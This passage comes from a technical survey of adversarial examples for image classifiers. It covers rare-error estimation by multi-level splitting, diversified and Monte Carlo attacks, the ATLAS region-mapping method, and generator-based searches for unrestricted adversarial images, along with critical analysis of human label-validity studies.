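4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or falls below the level. This makes the copies different from one another.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that passed.

Suppose the procedure uses twelve levels and one image in ten passes each. The probability of an error is then 0.1¹² = 10⁻¹². With 10,000 independent images, the estimate for each level has a relative error of about 3%, which grows to about 3% × √12 ≈ 10% over twelve levels. At 1,000 steps per image at each level, the procedure evaluates the network about 120 million times.

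Direct sampling would need to find about 100 errors to reach the same accuracy, which means sampling about 10¹⁴ images. At the speed of direct sampling in the MNIST experiments by Webb and colleagues, this would take about nine months. Even ten billion images would have only a 1% chance of including an error.

If the random steps mix well, the final images are also a fair sample of the errors in the ball, which an ordinary attack doesn't provide.

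If the ball contains no errors, the level never reaches 0. The algorithm therefore stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. It reports a positive estimate only when it has found an actual error, but errors may still exist when it reports zero.

### Comparison with proofs and direct sampling

*Formal verification* tries to prove that no input in a given set breaks a stated property, or to find an input that does. Webb and colleagues compared their splitting method with known answers for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of its 500 properties, 172 have counterexamples and 328 provably have none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while direct sampling with ten billion inputs missed the counterexamples to eight. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

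That network has only six inputs, so the image experiments are a better test of the method in many dimensions. Webb and colleagues used small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a network with about two million weights on CIFAR-100. The estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever errors were common enough to be counted that way. CIFAR-10 needed more random steps per level than MNIST for similar accuracy. No independent check was possible for the rarest errors, which are the ones splitting is meant to measure.

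The method's accuracy also depends on its settings and on the score. On the collision network, keeping half of the images at each level gave more biased estimates than keeping a tenth. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *SCARCE* that standard splitting systematically overestimated the error rate on altered MNIST digits, even after tuning. Replacing the score with a learned measure of closeness to known failures cut the average error of the estimates by a factor of 400 to 500, but this measure needs labelled examples of failures before the search begins.

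*Importance sampling*, another standard method for rare events, draws more samples near the likeliest errors and then corrects for the oversampling. This requires knowing where those errors are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried this on an MNIST network with two layers of 20 units and found that a full correction would involve a huge number of such error locations, so the nearest error is evidently a poor summary of where the errors around a digit lie.

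Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network during training with Wong and Kolter's certified defence, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. The share of errors fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. The defence's certificates could not show this, because computing them for 0.2 or 0.3 required more memory than the graphics card had.

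### What a tiny share leaves open

In the last experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any share below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. On MNIST, a box-shaped error region's share could fall below this threshold even if the region extended across 72% of the ball's width along every axis.

The nearest error can be close even when the share of errors is small. For an error rate of 10⁻¹² under noise of 0.01 per pixel value, the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues tested gives a distance of only about 0.07. An attacker with access to gradients could easily find an error that close.

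Webb and colleagues accept this limit. They recommend their measure for errors that arise by chance and say that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when there is an effective adversary. Later papers use the complement of the share, *probabilistic robustness*, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes as the proportion of altered images in the ball that are not adversarial. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for it.

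This goal can be much easier to reach than worst-case robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some problems, worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily more data than ordinary training, but tolerating even an arbitrarily small share of errors removes the need for extra data.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, turned the share into a training objective. They state their bound using the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel and leave Markov's inequality:

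share of errors ≤ average loss on random nearby images / smallest loss on any error

A network that mislabels an image gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that image is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average loss over nearby images is 0.01, for example, the network can mislabel at most 1.4% of them.

To estimate the average loss, Zhang and colleagues draw adversarial images using *Langevin dynamics*, which combines gradient steps with random noise. They give each image a weight that shrinks exponentially as its loss rises. In theory, this weighting exactly cancels the sampling bias toward high-loss images, so the objective is the average loss under ordinary random noise. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, but these gains are not evidence of resistance to the worst change an attacker can find.

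### Why repeated attacks find similar images

A simple way to collect many adversarial images is to run one attack from many random starting points. Mądry and colleagues did this and reached end points that were far apart in pixel space. Almost any two random points in a ball with thousands of dimensions are far apart, though, so these distances are weak evidence of variety.

In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) measured how much the network's class scores differed between starting points. For a robust CIFAR-10 network, the scores at uniformly random starts were only 0.38 apart on average. Random noise mostly moves an image parallel to the decision boundary, so the scores are nearly the same at each start, and the gradient tends to push each image towards the same wrong class.

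*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) found direct evidence of this on CIFAR-10. During Auto-PGD, a widely used version of projected gradient descent, the highest-scoring wrong class changed for only 1.36% of images. It changed for 42.47% with the conjugate gradient method, which adds a multiple of the previous search direction to the current gradient.

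The more varied search fooled the network on more images than Auto-PGD did for 63 of the 64 robust models tested. The gain was about one percentage point or less on most models, but 6.1 points on one. When the more varied search succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two had moved toward different wrong classes in 96.14% of cases.

Tashiro and colleagues varied the starting points instead. Their *output-diversified sampling* picks a random vector w, with one weight between −1 and 1 for each class. It then moves the image within the permitted ball in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the class scores, w·z(x). After two such steps, an ordinary attack starts from the resulting image. Each restart uses new weights.

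The scores of these starts had an average pairwise distance of 6.41, about 17 times that of uniform starts. Two steps of projected gradient descent gave a distance of only 0.43, so the difference came from the random weights, not the extra computation.

With 20 restarts, diversified starts lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% and a robust ImageNet network's accuracy from 43.5% to 42.3%. The best earlier attack, which targeted different wrong classes in turn, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.03% using 180,000 steps per image. A tuned version of the attack with diversified starts lowered it to 44.00% using 3,000 steps per image.

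The idea also helps when the attacker cannot compute the target's gradients. Tashiro and colleagues chose directions using substitute networks trained on ImageNet, then tested those directions on the target. This cut the average number of queries for one attack from 909 to 242. Directions chosen using substitute networks with random weights didn't produce varied outputs on the target, so the benefit depends on features that trained networks share.

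All these gains are increases in the number of photographs for which an attack finds at least one error. They show that uniform restarts miss some errors, but they don't measure how much of the adversarial region the new starts reach.

### Sampling with momentum

In *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to sample from the region itself. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* treats the current point as a puck sliding over a landscape, here shaped by the classifier's loss. Momentum carries the puck a long way before the algorithm accepts or rejects its new position. When implemented exactly, the method visits each area in proportion to its probability under a chosen distribution.

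The attack builds momentum from earlier gradients and adjusts its step size along the way. After each trajectory, it accepts or rejects the result and starts another. It keeps every image within a norm ball. Wang and colleagues argue that the frequencies of the sampled images reflect the true distribution of adversarial images.

However, the attack changes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in ways that remove the guarantee behind this claim. The standard method draws a new random momentum for each trajectory and follows a path it could exactly retrace. The attack starts every trajectory with zero momentum, changes its step sizes during it, and pushes images back into the ball when they leave. It may still find varied images, but their frequencies needn't match the intended distribution.

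The main experiments were also poor tests of sampling, because they used only two trajectories of 50 steps each. Images that the new attack made on one CIFAR-10 network, a ResNeXt, fooled a different network, a DenseNet, 78.37% of the time. The rate was 69.13% for projected gradient descent and 76.55% when ordinary momentum was added, so most of the improvement came from momentum. A single trajectory of the new attack, with no accepting or rejecting, already reached 77.09%.

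In a more relevant test, Wang and colleagues used many samples made from just 50 training images for adversarial training. They achieved about the same robustness as training with other attacks that used up to 100 times as many images. This suggests that the samples around each image were varied enough to be useful, although it doesn't measure how completely they covered the region.

### ATLAS: a map of the adversarial score

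*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) introduced ATLAS, a method for estimating where an entire adversarial region lies. Like MAP-Elites, it returns a set of images from one black-box search, but it also returns a model that predicts which other inputs are adversarial.

For images, ATLAS searches the latent codes of a fixed generative network that makes pictures of a requested class. The attacker chooses a source class for the generator, such as stingray, and a wrong label for the classifier, such as great white shark. Codes may vary only within a box around their average, but the pictures they produce can be any distance apart in pixels. ATLAS therefore differs from the splitting estimates, the diversified restarts and the Monte Carlo attack, which search a norm ball around a photograph.

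The adversarial score of a picture is the classifier's score for the wrong label minus its highest score for any other class. It is zero or more when the attack succeeds. The difference between the classifier's scores for two classes equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so an attacker who can see only the probabilities can still compute the adversarial score.

A *Gaussian process* acts as a surrogate for the classifier. It uses the codes queried so far to predict the adversarial score μ of any new code and to estimate the uncertainty σ of that prediction. With only a few hundred queries, these predictions can be badly wrong. ATLAS therefore withholds some uniformly random queries from the surrogate's training data and trains a second model on them to predict the surrogate's errors. Subtracting the predicted errors from the surrogate's predictions gives a corrected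 surrogate.

ATLAS then chooses the centres of small boxes in which to sample. Two of these *trust regions* explore the edge of the adversarial region and two explore its interior. The main terms that rank candidate centres are:

- edge: cβσ − |μ|
- interior: βσ + βσP(1 − P) + wP

Here P = Φ(μ/σ) is the estimated probability that the code is adversarial, and β, c and w are fixed weights. The edge formula favours codes with uncertain scores close to zero, while the interior formula favours codes that are probably adversarial. An extra term keeps the centres apart.

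Suppose code A has a predicted score of 0.1, code B has one of 3, and both have an uncertainty of 1. With β = 1.96, c = 2 and w = 40, the edge values are 3.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so A is the better centre for exploring the edge. The interior values are 24.0 for A and 41.9 for B, so B is better for exploring the interior. After sampling in all four boxes, ATLAS refits its models and chooses new boxes.

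### Spread, score entropy and depth

Gibson and colleagues use three main measures to describe a set of adversarial inputs:

- *Spread* is the average distance between pairs of inputs in the set. In tests where the true region is known, they divide this by the spread of a sample from that region.
- *Score entropy* shows how evenly the inputs cover the range of adversarial scores. With the range divided into 20 bins and a share pₖ of the inputs in bin k, it is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 20.
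- *Depth* is the highest score found, as a fraction of the highest possible score, with both measured from the threshold for success.

The score entropy is 0 if all the inputs fall into one bin, ln 4 / ln 20 ≈ 0.46 if they are divided equally among four bins, and 1 if they are divided equally among all 20.

Spread can be misleading by itself, because two tight clusters at opposite ends of a region have a large average distance between inputs even though nothing between them has been sampled. For images, Gibson and colleagues therefore also measure *spacing*, the average distance from each input to its nearest neighbour divided by the spread. Low spacing indicates tight clusters.

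### Tests on known regions

In their first tests, Gibson and colleagues replaced the classifier with three mathematical functions that have complicated landscapes, in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. They set the threshold so that the target region filled 5% of the space. They used 650 queries and measured *recall*, the share of the true region that the surrogate identified, and *precision*, the share of its positive predictions that were correct.

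Correcting the surrogate's errors had a large effect in 100 dimensions. These are the results with none of the 650 queries used for correction and with 50:

| Function | Recall, none | Recall, 50 | Precision, none | Precision, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 9.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% | 60.3% |
| Rastrigin | 0.2% | 20.3% | 94.6% | 54.0% |
| Rosenbrock | 5.3% | 43.6% | 90.2% | 52.2% |

Without correction, the surrogate for the Rastrigin function classified almost nothing as adversarial, which made its few positive predictions reliable. Correction raised recall a hundredfold, but the surrogate still missed about four fifths of the adversarial region, and nearly half of its positive predictions were wrong. Even so, the corrected map was informative, because guessing at random would give a precision of 5%.

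In the main comparison, which used 112 queries for correction, ATLAS had higher recall than two earlier region-finding methods on all nine combinations of function and dimension. But the result for the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function depended on tuning. Recall was 18.7% with weights chosen for that function and fell to 3.5% with one default setting for all the functions, below the 14.9% of one of the earlier methods.

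Searching both the edge and the interior also made ATLAS more reliable. On the same Rastrigin function, sampling only the interior put 90.9% of the queries inside the region but gave a recall of 0.6%. Sampling only the edge gave a recall of 16.2% but put just 1.5% of the queries inside. Sampling both put half of the queries inside and gave the highest recall. On the 100-dimensional Rosenbrock function, however, sampling only the edge gave a higher recall (62.5%) than sampling both (41.0%).

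ATLAS reached greater depths than the earlier methods in every test. In 100 dimensions, 32.8% of its Rosenbrock inputs scored higher than any of 50,000 random inputs from the true region. This is impressive as a search result, but it means the set is not a fair sample of the region. Nearly all of the volume has scores close to the threshold, so a set with high score entropy must contain far more high-scoring inputs than a random sample would. High entropy is useful for finding failures of different strengths, but it doesn't show which failures are common.

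### Comparisons on image classifiers

Gibson and colleagues then tested five image classifiers with 20 pairs of source and target classes each. They compared ATLAS with NES, which estimates gradients from random queries, SignHunter, which searches for the best signs of the gradient, and BayesOpt, which also uses a surrogate but looks for a single success. Each had 650 queries per pair. The averages were:

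| Classifier | Entropy, ATLAS | Entropy, NES | Entropy, SignHunter | Spread, ATLAS | Spread, NES | Spread, SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.816 | 1.94 | 1.14 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.818 | 0.804 | 0.762 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 2.92 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.823 | 0.803 | 0.770 | 1.88 | 1.24 | 3.00 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.609 | 0.720 | 0.538 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 2.47 |
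| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.583 | 3.82 | 2.43 | 3.37 |

ATLAS had the highest score entropy on four of the five classifiers, but some of the differences were too small to matter. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it beat NES by only 0.014, while each method's results had a standard deviation of at least 0.2 across class pairs.

SignHunter had the widest spread on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found more adversarial images than ATLAS on every classifier. But its images were tightly clustered, with a spacing of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for ATLAS. NES had about the same spacing as ATLAS, but its images were closer together overall. ATLAS is thus a good compromise between the measures, though not the best on all of them.

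BayesOpt needed fewer queries to find a first success, averaging 36 to 130 compared with 83 to 229 for ATLAS. It then stopped, so the experiment did not measure how varied a set of adversarial images it could have produced.

A whole set of adversarial images can suggest what a classifier relies on. Every picture in the set of stingrays that the ImageNet network labelled "great white shark" showed open ocean, and Gibson and colleagues conclude that the network probably relies on the ocean to recognise sharks. But most stingray pictures contain water, so a better test would compare these pictures with generated stingrays that the network labelled correctly, or change the background and keep the animal the same.

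They also report no study of how people label the pictures. A generator prompted for one class can produce an ambiguous picture or one of another class, so the classifier's "wrong" label may be reasonable. Some of the errors ATLAS maps may therefore come from the generator rather than the classifier.

### Judging coverage without knowing the region

Recall requires a sample of the true region, which was available for the mathematical functions but not for the image classifiers. Spread, entropy and spacing describe only the images that a search has found. The *Diversity Index* that Yamamura and colleagues proposed, which measures how strongly the points along a search path cluster, has the same limitation. A search could score well on these four measures and still miss part of the region entirely.

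When errors are fairly common, uniform random sampling can supply the missing reference. It also directly estimates the share of errors, as in the work by Webb and colleagues, but over the box of latent codes instead of a norm ball. In the ATLAS experiments, 650 random codes produced an average of 1.2 successes (about 0.2%) on MNIST, 5.2 (about 0.8%) on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 10.9 (about 1.7%) on the adversarially trained one.

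A larger random sample could test the map that ATLAS learns. At a success rate of 0.8%, about 12,500 random codes should contain 100 successes, and the proportion of these that the surrogate identifies would directly estimate its recall. This would require far more queries than the search itself, but the sample would be needed only once per evaluation. For much rarer errors, multi-level splitting could provide the reference sample.

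Researchers can also estimate the total number of clusters of adversarial images from the overlap between two independent searches. If one search finds 100 clusters, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, then the first has found half of the second's clusters. If the searches are independent, the first has also found about half of all clusters, so the total is about 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. However, attacks on the same classifier tend to find the same easy errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

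## Searching a generative network for misclassified images

ATLAS searches for adversarial images among those a generative network can produce. Researchers developed this kind of search between 2017 and 2019, when most attacks still altered the pixels of an existing photograph. Its main weakness is that the generator may produce an image of the wrong class. In the best-known example of such a search, Song and colleagues fooled classifiers that provably resist small changes, and people agreed with the intended label for almost nine images in ten.

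### Generators and latent codes

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator g turns a latent code z, usually a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial images.

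A class-conditional generator also takes a label y, so g(z, 3) should be a handwritten 3 for any code z, with the handwriting varying by code. One design, AC-GAN, encourages this with an *auxiliary classifier*, which learns to label both real and generated images. The generator's loss falls when the auxiliary classifier assigns the generated image to the requested class.

### Searching near a given image

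Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from an existing image x and looked for a similar one with a different label. A GAN only turns codes into images, so they trained a second network, an inverter I, to estimate the code of a given image. Their adversarial image is g(z*), where z* is the code closest to I(x) that satisfies

f(g(z*)) ≠ f(x)

The search draws 5,000 random codes within a small radius of I(x) and widens the radius until at least one code changes the classifier's label, then keeps the closest code that does. A faster version starts with a wide radius and repeatedly narrows it. Neither version needs gradients, so the method also works on a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees.

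On 100 MNIST digits, the average distance between the two codes was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a LeNet with 98.71%. Among 80 neural networks, the more accurate ones also tended to need larger changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

However, their condition only requires the label to change, and the new label may be right. If the code moves far enough, a 3 turns into an 8, and a perfect classifier would change its label too. This could explain part of the correlation, because an accurate classifier may keep the original label until the digit itself changes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes to the code can alter the class. In their pilot study, people judged 88% of the images that fooled the random forest to look handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled LeNet. The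 researchers didn't ask them which digit each image showed.

The same problem appears in their pictures of churches and towers. To change the classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. These changes suggest what the classifier relies on, but some of them also make the picture look more like a tower to a person.

### Searching from a random code

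Song and colleagues needed no starting image. They chose the class to draw, y_source, and the wrong label they wanted, y_target, and searched for a code as follows:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Change z by gradient descent on a loss L, for 100 to 500 steps depending on the experiment.
3. If the classifier gives g(z, y_source) the label y_target, keep the image. Otherwise, start again with a new z⁰.

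The loss is L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights and

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max{|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0}
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

L₀ falls as the target classifier f becomes more confident in the wrong label. L₁ penalises each of the code's m numbers for moving more than ε from its starting value. With ε = 0.1, a number that moves by 0.05 adds nothing to L₁, while one that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2/m. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident that the image still shows the intended class.

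L₁ makes the results diverse. Without it, searches from different codes could all end at the one image that best fools the classifier. The penalty keeps each search near its own random start, and a good generator produces different images from different starts. It also keeps the code in a region where the generator probably produces an image of the right class.

Song and colleagues used L₂ only for the house numbers in SVHN and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the classifiers had to label male or female. They set λ₂ to zero for MNIST, so label validity there depended on the generator and on staying near z⁰.

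An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so L₀ instead rewards confidence in the highest-scoring wrong class. Another version adds a small learned change to every pixel, limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. If the generator could only return photographs from the test set, this version would be much like an ordinary perturbation attack.

### Results against defended classifiers

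Song and colleagues first attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier, they made 1,000 images of each digit that the classifier misclassified. Five crowd workers then labelled each image, with an "N/A" option if it showed no digit, and the majority vote decided the true label. The same procedure labelled 99.6% of real MNIST digits correctly.

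The workers assigned the intended label to 86.6% of the images that fooled the first classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the second. The rates were much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to redraw it that fool a classifier but still look like a 1. Excluding the digit 1 raises the averages to 90.8% and 92.3%.

Kolter and Wong's defence certifies 94.2% of MNIST test images against changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel value, so no attack within that limit can succeed on more than 5.8% of them. The figures above don't refute this, because the generated images are new digits, which the certificates don't cover. A new digit in someone's real handwriting would usually be outside the limit too, because two people's digits almost always differ by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel.

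The 88.8% and the 5.8% also measure different things. The search restarts until it succeeds, so 88.8% is the share of successful images that people accepted. It doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on generated digits or how many restarts the search needed.

An attacker could also fool these classifiers by making larger pixel changes. To match the success of the generated images, Song and colleagues had to raise the limit on those changes to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second. They paired each adversarial image with a real digit and asked people which was synthetic. People identified the heavily altered digits 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2%. The generated images therefore looked more natural, but they were still fairly easy to spot, since guessing would give 50%.

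The targeted attack without pixel changes succeeded against adversarially trained networks for 85.2% of images on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA. Mądry and colleagues had built the MNIST network, which the best published perturbation attack had fooled only 10.4% of the time. The SVHN result is weaker evidence against adversarial training, since ordinary projected gradient descent already fooled that network 59.9% of the time.

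Song and colleagues then gave the images that had fooled the Mądry network to other MNIST classifiers, after removing those with the wrong label according to the workers. The accuracies were:

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated | Generated, with pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target, undefended | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, undefended | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
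| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without pixel changes, the undefended network with the same design as the target got 4.9% of the images wrong, while the certified classifiers got 22.9% and 15.7% wrong. Most of these images therefore exploit errors specific to the target, and resistance to small changes did not help a classifier label them correctly. The pixel changes improved transfer to every classifier except the one by Raghunathan and colleagues.

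### When the generator draws the wrong class

Human label checks are especially important when searching for misclassified images, because the search also collects images in which the generator drew the wrong class, and these tend to make up a larger share of the results as the classifier improves. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class 2% of the time and a classifier mislabels 1% of the good drawings. Out of 1,000 images, about 20 are bad drawings and about 10 are good drawings that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier labels all the bad drawings as what they actually show, it disagrees with the requested class about 30 times, but only a third of those disagreements are its own errors. If its error rate on good drawings falls to 0.1%, its errors make up only about 5% of the disagreements.

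Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured this effect on MNIST. They drew images from a generator that had not been adapted to any classifier and kept those that the target classifier did not label as the requested digit. People agreed with the requested digit for only 66% of these images.

Song and colleagues argue that the classifier, rather than the generator, is usually at fault. They reason that a random linear function with few inputs and many outputs changes less per output, on average, than one with many inputs and few outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels and a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so a small change should affect the classifier more. But the proof assumes that the function's weights are independent, which is unlikely for a generator that moves a whole pen stroke at once.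 The digit 1 is also a counterexample in practice, because people rejected over half of the 1s that fooled the first certified classifier.

The results also depend on the voting rule. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets, so a stricter rule would have rejected many that passed by majority vote. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, have more ambiguous labels, so their success rates may not carry over to subjects that are harder to label.

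Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, go further and argue that none of the human studies they reviewed, including this one, gives statistically significant evidence about whether such images look unmodified. They recommend calculating the sample size beforehand, screening for colour blindness and checking that participants pay attention. The criticism applies more to the tests of realism than to the label votes. With 10,000 images per certified classifier, the sampling error in the 88.8% is only about 0.3 percentage points, though a large sample doesn't correct for careless raters.

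Fazlija and colleagues also separate two requirements. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and they must rate it as no more modified than real images, within a set tolerance. A generated 3 can fail the second requirement and still clearly be a 3. Their formal definition covers only altered images, not images made from scratch.

Later searches have tried to improve validity without losing variety. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of latent codes and requires the resulting images to be varied and correctly recognisable to people. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of restricting the codes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Mixing codes using a binary search found more classifier errors than random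 truncation, which limits how unusual the codes can be. Mixing also improved validity and diversity, so these two goals don't always conflict.

### Birds against bicycles

In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), written by a group mostly from Google Brain, proposed a public contest in which attackers could submit any image. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find easy. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently chose the other. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this vote made it possible to accept arbitrary images. A half-drawn bird from a faulty generator would be disqualified, even if the classifier confidently labelled it a bicycle.

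Classifiers could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To stop them from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images. A classifier could abstain on every adversarial image without penalty, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. This made the task easier in one respect, since a defence could win by abstaining on anything that looked unlike an ordinary photograph, even if it could not recognise a strange bicycle.

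Attackers would have the full code and weights of every defence. The organisers planned to publish the submitted attacks each week. The first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on it would win half the total prize money.

Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small changes to every pixel, changes limited by ℓ2 distance, and rotations and shifts. They warned that defences designed for these attacks might fail against others. The contest's project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results, with accuracy measured on the 80% of images where each classifier was most confident. An ordinary ResNet scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts but 1.6% and 4.0% against the other two attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% against all three.

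The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying this result and preparing the full contest. According to a copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code was last changed in September 2020, and the page still described the contest as forthcoming. The warm-up showed that a classifier could withstand three known attacks on an easy task, but did not test whether one could withstand attackers who were free to generate any image of a bird or bicycle.

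*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest on the same theme. Its organisers wanted to encourage stronger attacks that make large, visible changes to an image without affecting what people recognise in it.

### Training the generator to deceive

Song and colleagues searched the codes of a fixed generator. Dunn and colleagues instead changed the generator's weights until most of its output fooled the target classifier. For an untargeted attack, they added a loss equal to the classifier's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other class.

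Simply adding this to the ordinary GAN loss worked badly. The gradients of the two losses came to point in almost opposite directions, so making an image more deceptive tended to make it less realistic. Dunn and colleagues made three changes:

- They started with a generator that could already draw realistic images.
- They multiplied the two losses after passing each through a function that levels off once the loss is low enough. An image that already fools the classifier then gains little from fooling it more strongly, and training can concentrate on realism.
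- At randomly chosen steps, they used only the ordinary GAN loss, which stopped deception from dominating.

Against Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST classifier, people saw the requested digit in 80% of the untargeted images, compared with 66% before the generator was adapted. Against an undefended classifier, the figure was 90%. Both differences are consistent with a generator depending less on poorly drawn digits when it can fool the classifier with well-drawn ones.

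Dunn and colleagues also checked ten images that looked similar to training digits. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between any of these and a training image was 0.838, far outside the certified limit of 0.1.

Once the generator is ready, each new image takes a single pass through it, while the earlier attack needs 100 to 500 optimisation steps. Dunn and colleagues estimate the speedup at 400 to 2,000 times. That estimate excludes the time spent adapting the generator, so the method saves time only when an attacker wants many images.

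Their main correction concerns adversarial training. When they trained a classifier on images from the attack by Song and colleagues, it soon learned to resist that attack, because the generator could produce only a fixed range of images. They repeatedly adapted their own generator by training it against the current classifier, then added 80,000 of its images to the training data and retrained the classifier. Even after 30 rounds, adapting the generator again could raise its success rate above 80%.

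However, this last figure counts disagreements between the classifier and the requested label, and Dunn and colleagues report no human labels for these rounds. A generator trained to fool the classifier could draw an 8 when asked for a 3. A classifier that correctly answered "8" would then count as fooled, and retraining would teach it the wrong label. The experiment shows that the generator kept producing disagreements, but not how many were the classifier's mistakes.

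The same doubt applies to their ImageNet results. They adapted BigGAN, a large published generator, and after only 40 training steps it fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time. It took around 100 steps to make more than 10% of the images receive one particular wrong label. In these targeted attacks, an automatic measure of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12. The method clearly scales to large photographs, but no human study checked the labels, so its rate of valid attacks on them is unknown.

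### Controlling style and detail

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, criticised the search by Song and colleagues because a small change to a latent code can alter the whole picture, sometimes making it unrealistic. They used Style-GAN, a generator that separates *style* variables from *noise* variables at each layer. In pictures of bedrooms, the style variables in the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers control the furniture, and those in the last layers control the colours and materials. The noise variables control only fine detail.

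Let s be the style variables, n the noise variables, and J the classifier's loss for the label it considers least likely. The attack lowers this loss by repeating one or both of these steps:

s ← s − ε·sign(∇ₛJ)

n ← n − δ·sign(∇ₙJ)

The attack applies fast-gradient steps inside the generator instead of to the pixels. For untargeted attacks, ε was 0.004 and δ was 0.1 or 0.2. Fooling the classifier usually took 2 to 10 steps, which limited how far the image could drift. An attacker can restrict the changes to certain layers, and can start from a real photograph by first finding variables that reproduce it.

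Label validity was much higher than in the earlier work. For 4,800 adversarial images of scenes, cars and cats, the majority vote of three workers matched the intended label 99.7% of the time after noise changes and 98.7% after style changes. Workers called 74.7% of unaltered Style-GAN pictures real, compared with 74.3% after noise changes and 70.8% after style changes, so most of the artificial look came from the generator rather than the attack.

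That label study didn't include the faces that Poursaeed and colleagues used for a male–female classifier. In some of those pictures, the attack removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. As with the sharpened church roofs, the attack changed features that people also use to choose the label, so the validity figure for scenes may not apply to faces.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a certified ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% after noise changes and 21.7% after style changes. The classifier's guarantee still holds, although they describe this as breaking the defence. The guarantee covers only changes up to a certain ℓ2 distance, and these images were much further from their originals in pixel space.

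Training on the generated images made classifiers more resistant to the attack and slightly more accurate on ordinary images:

| Task | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
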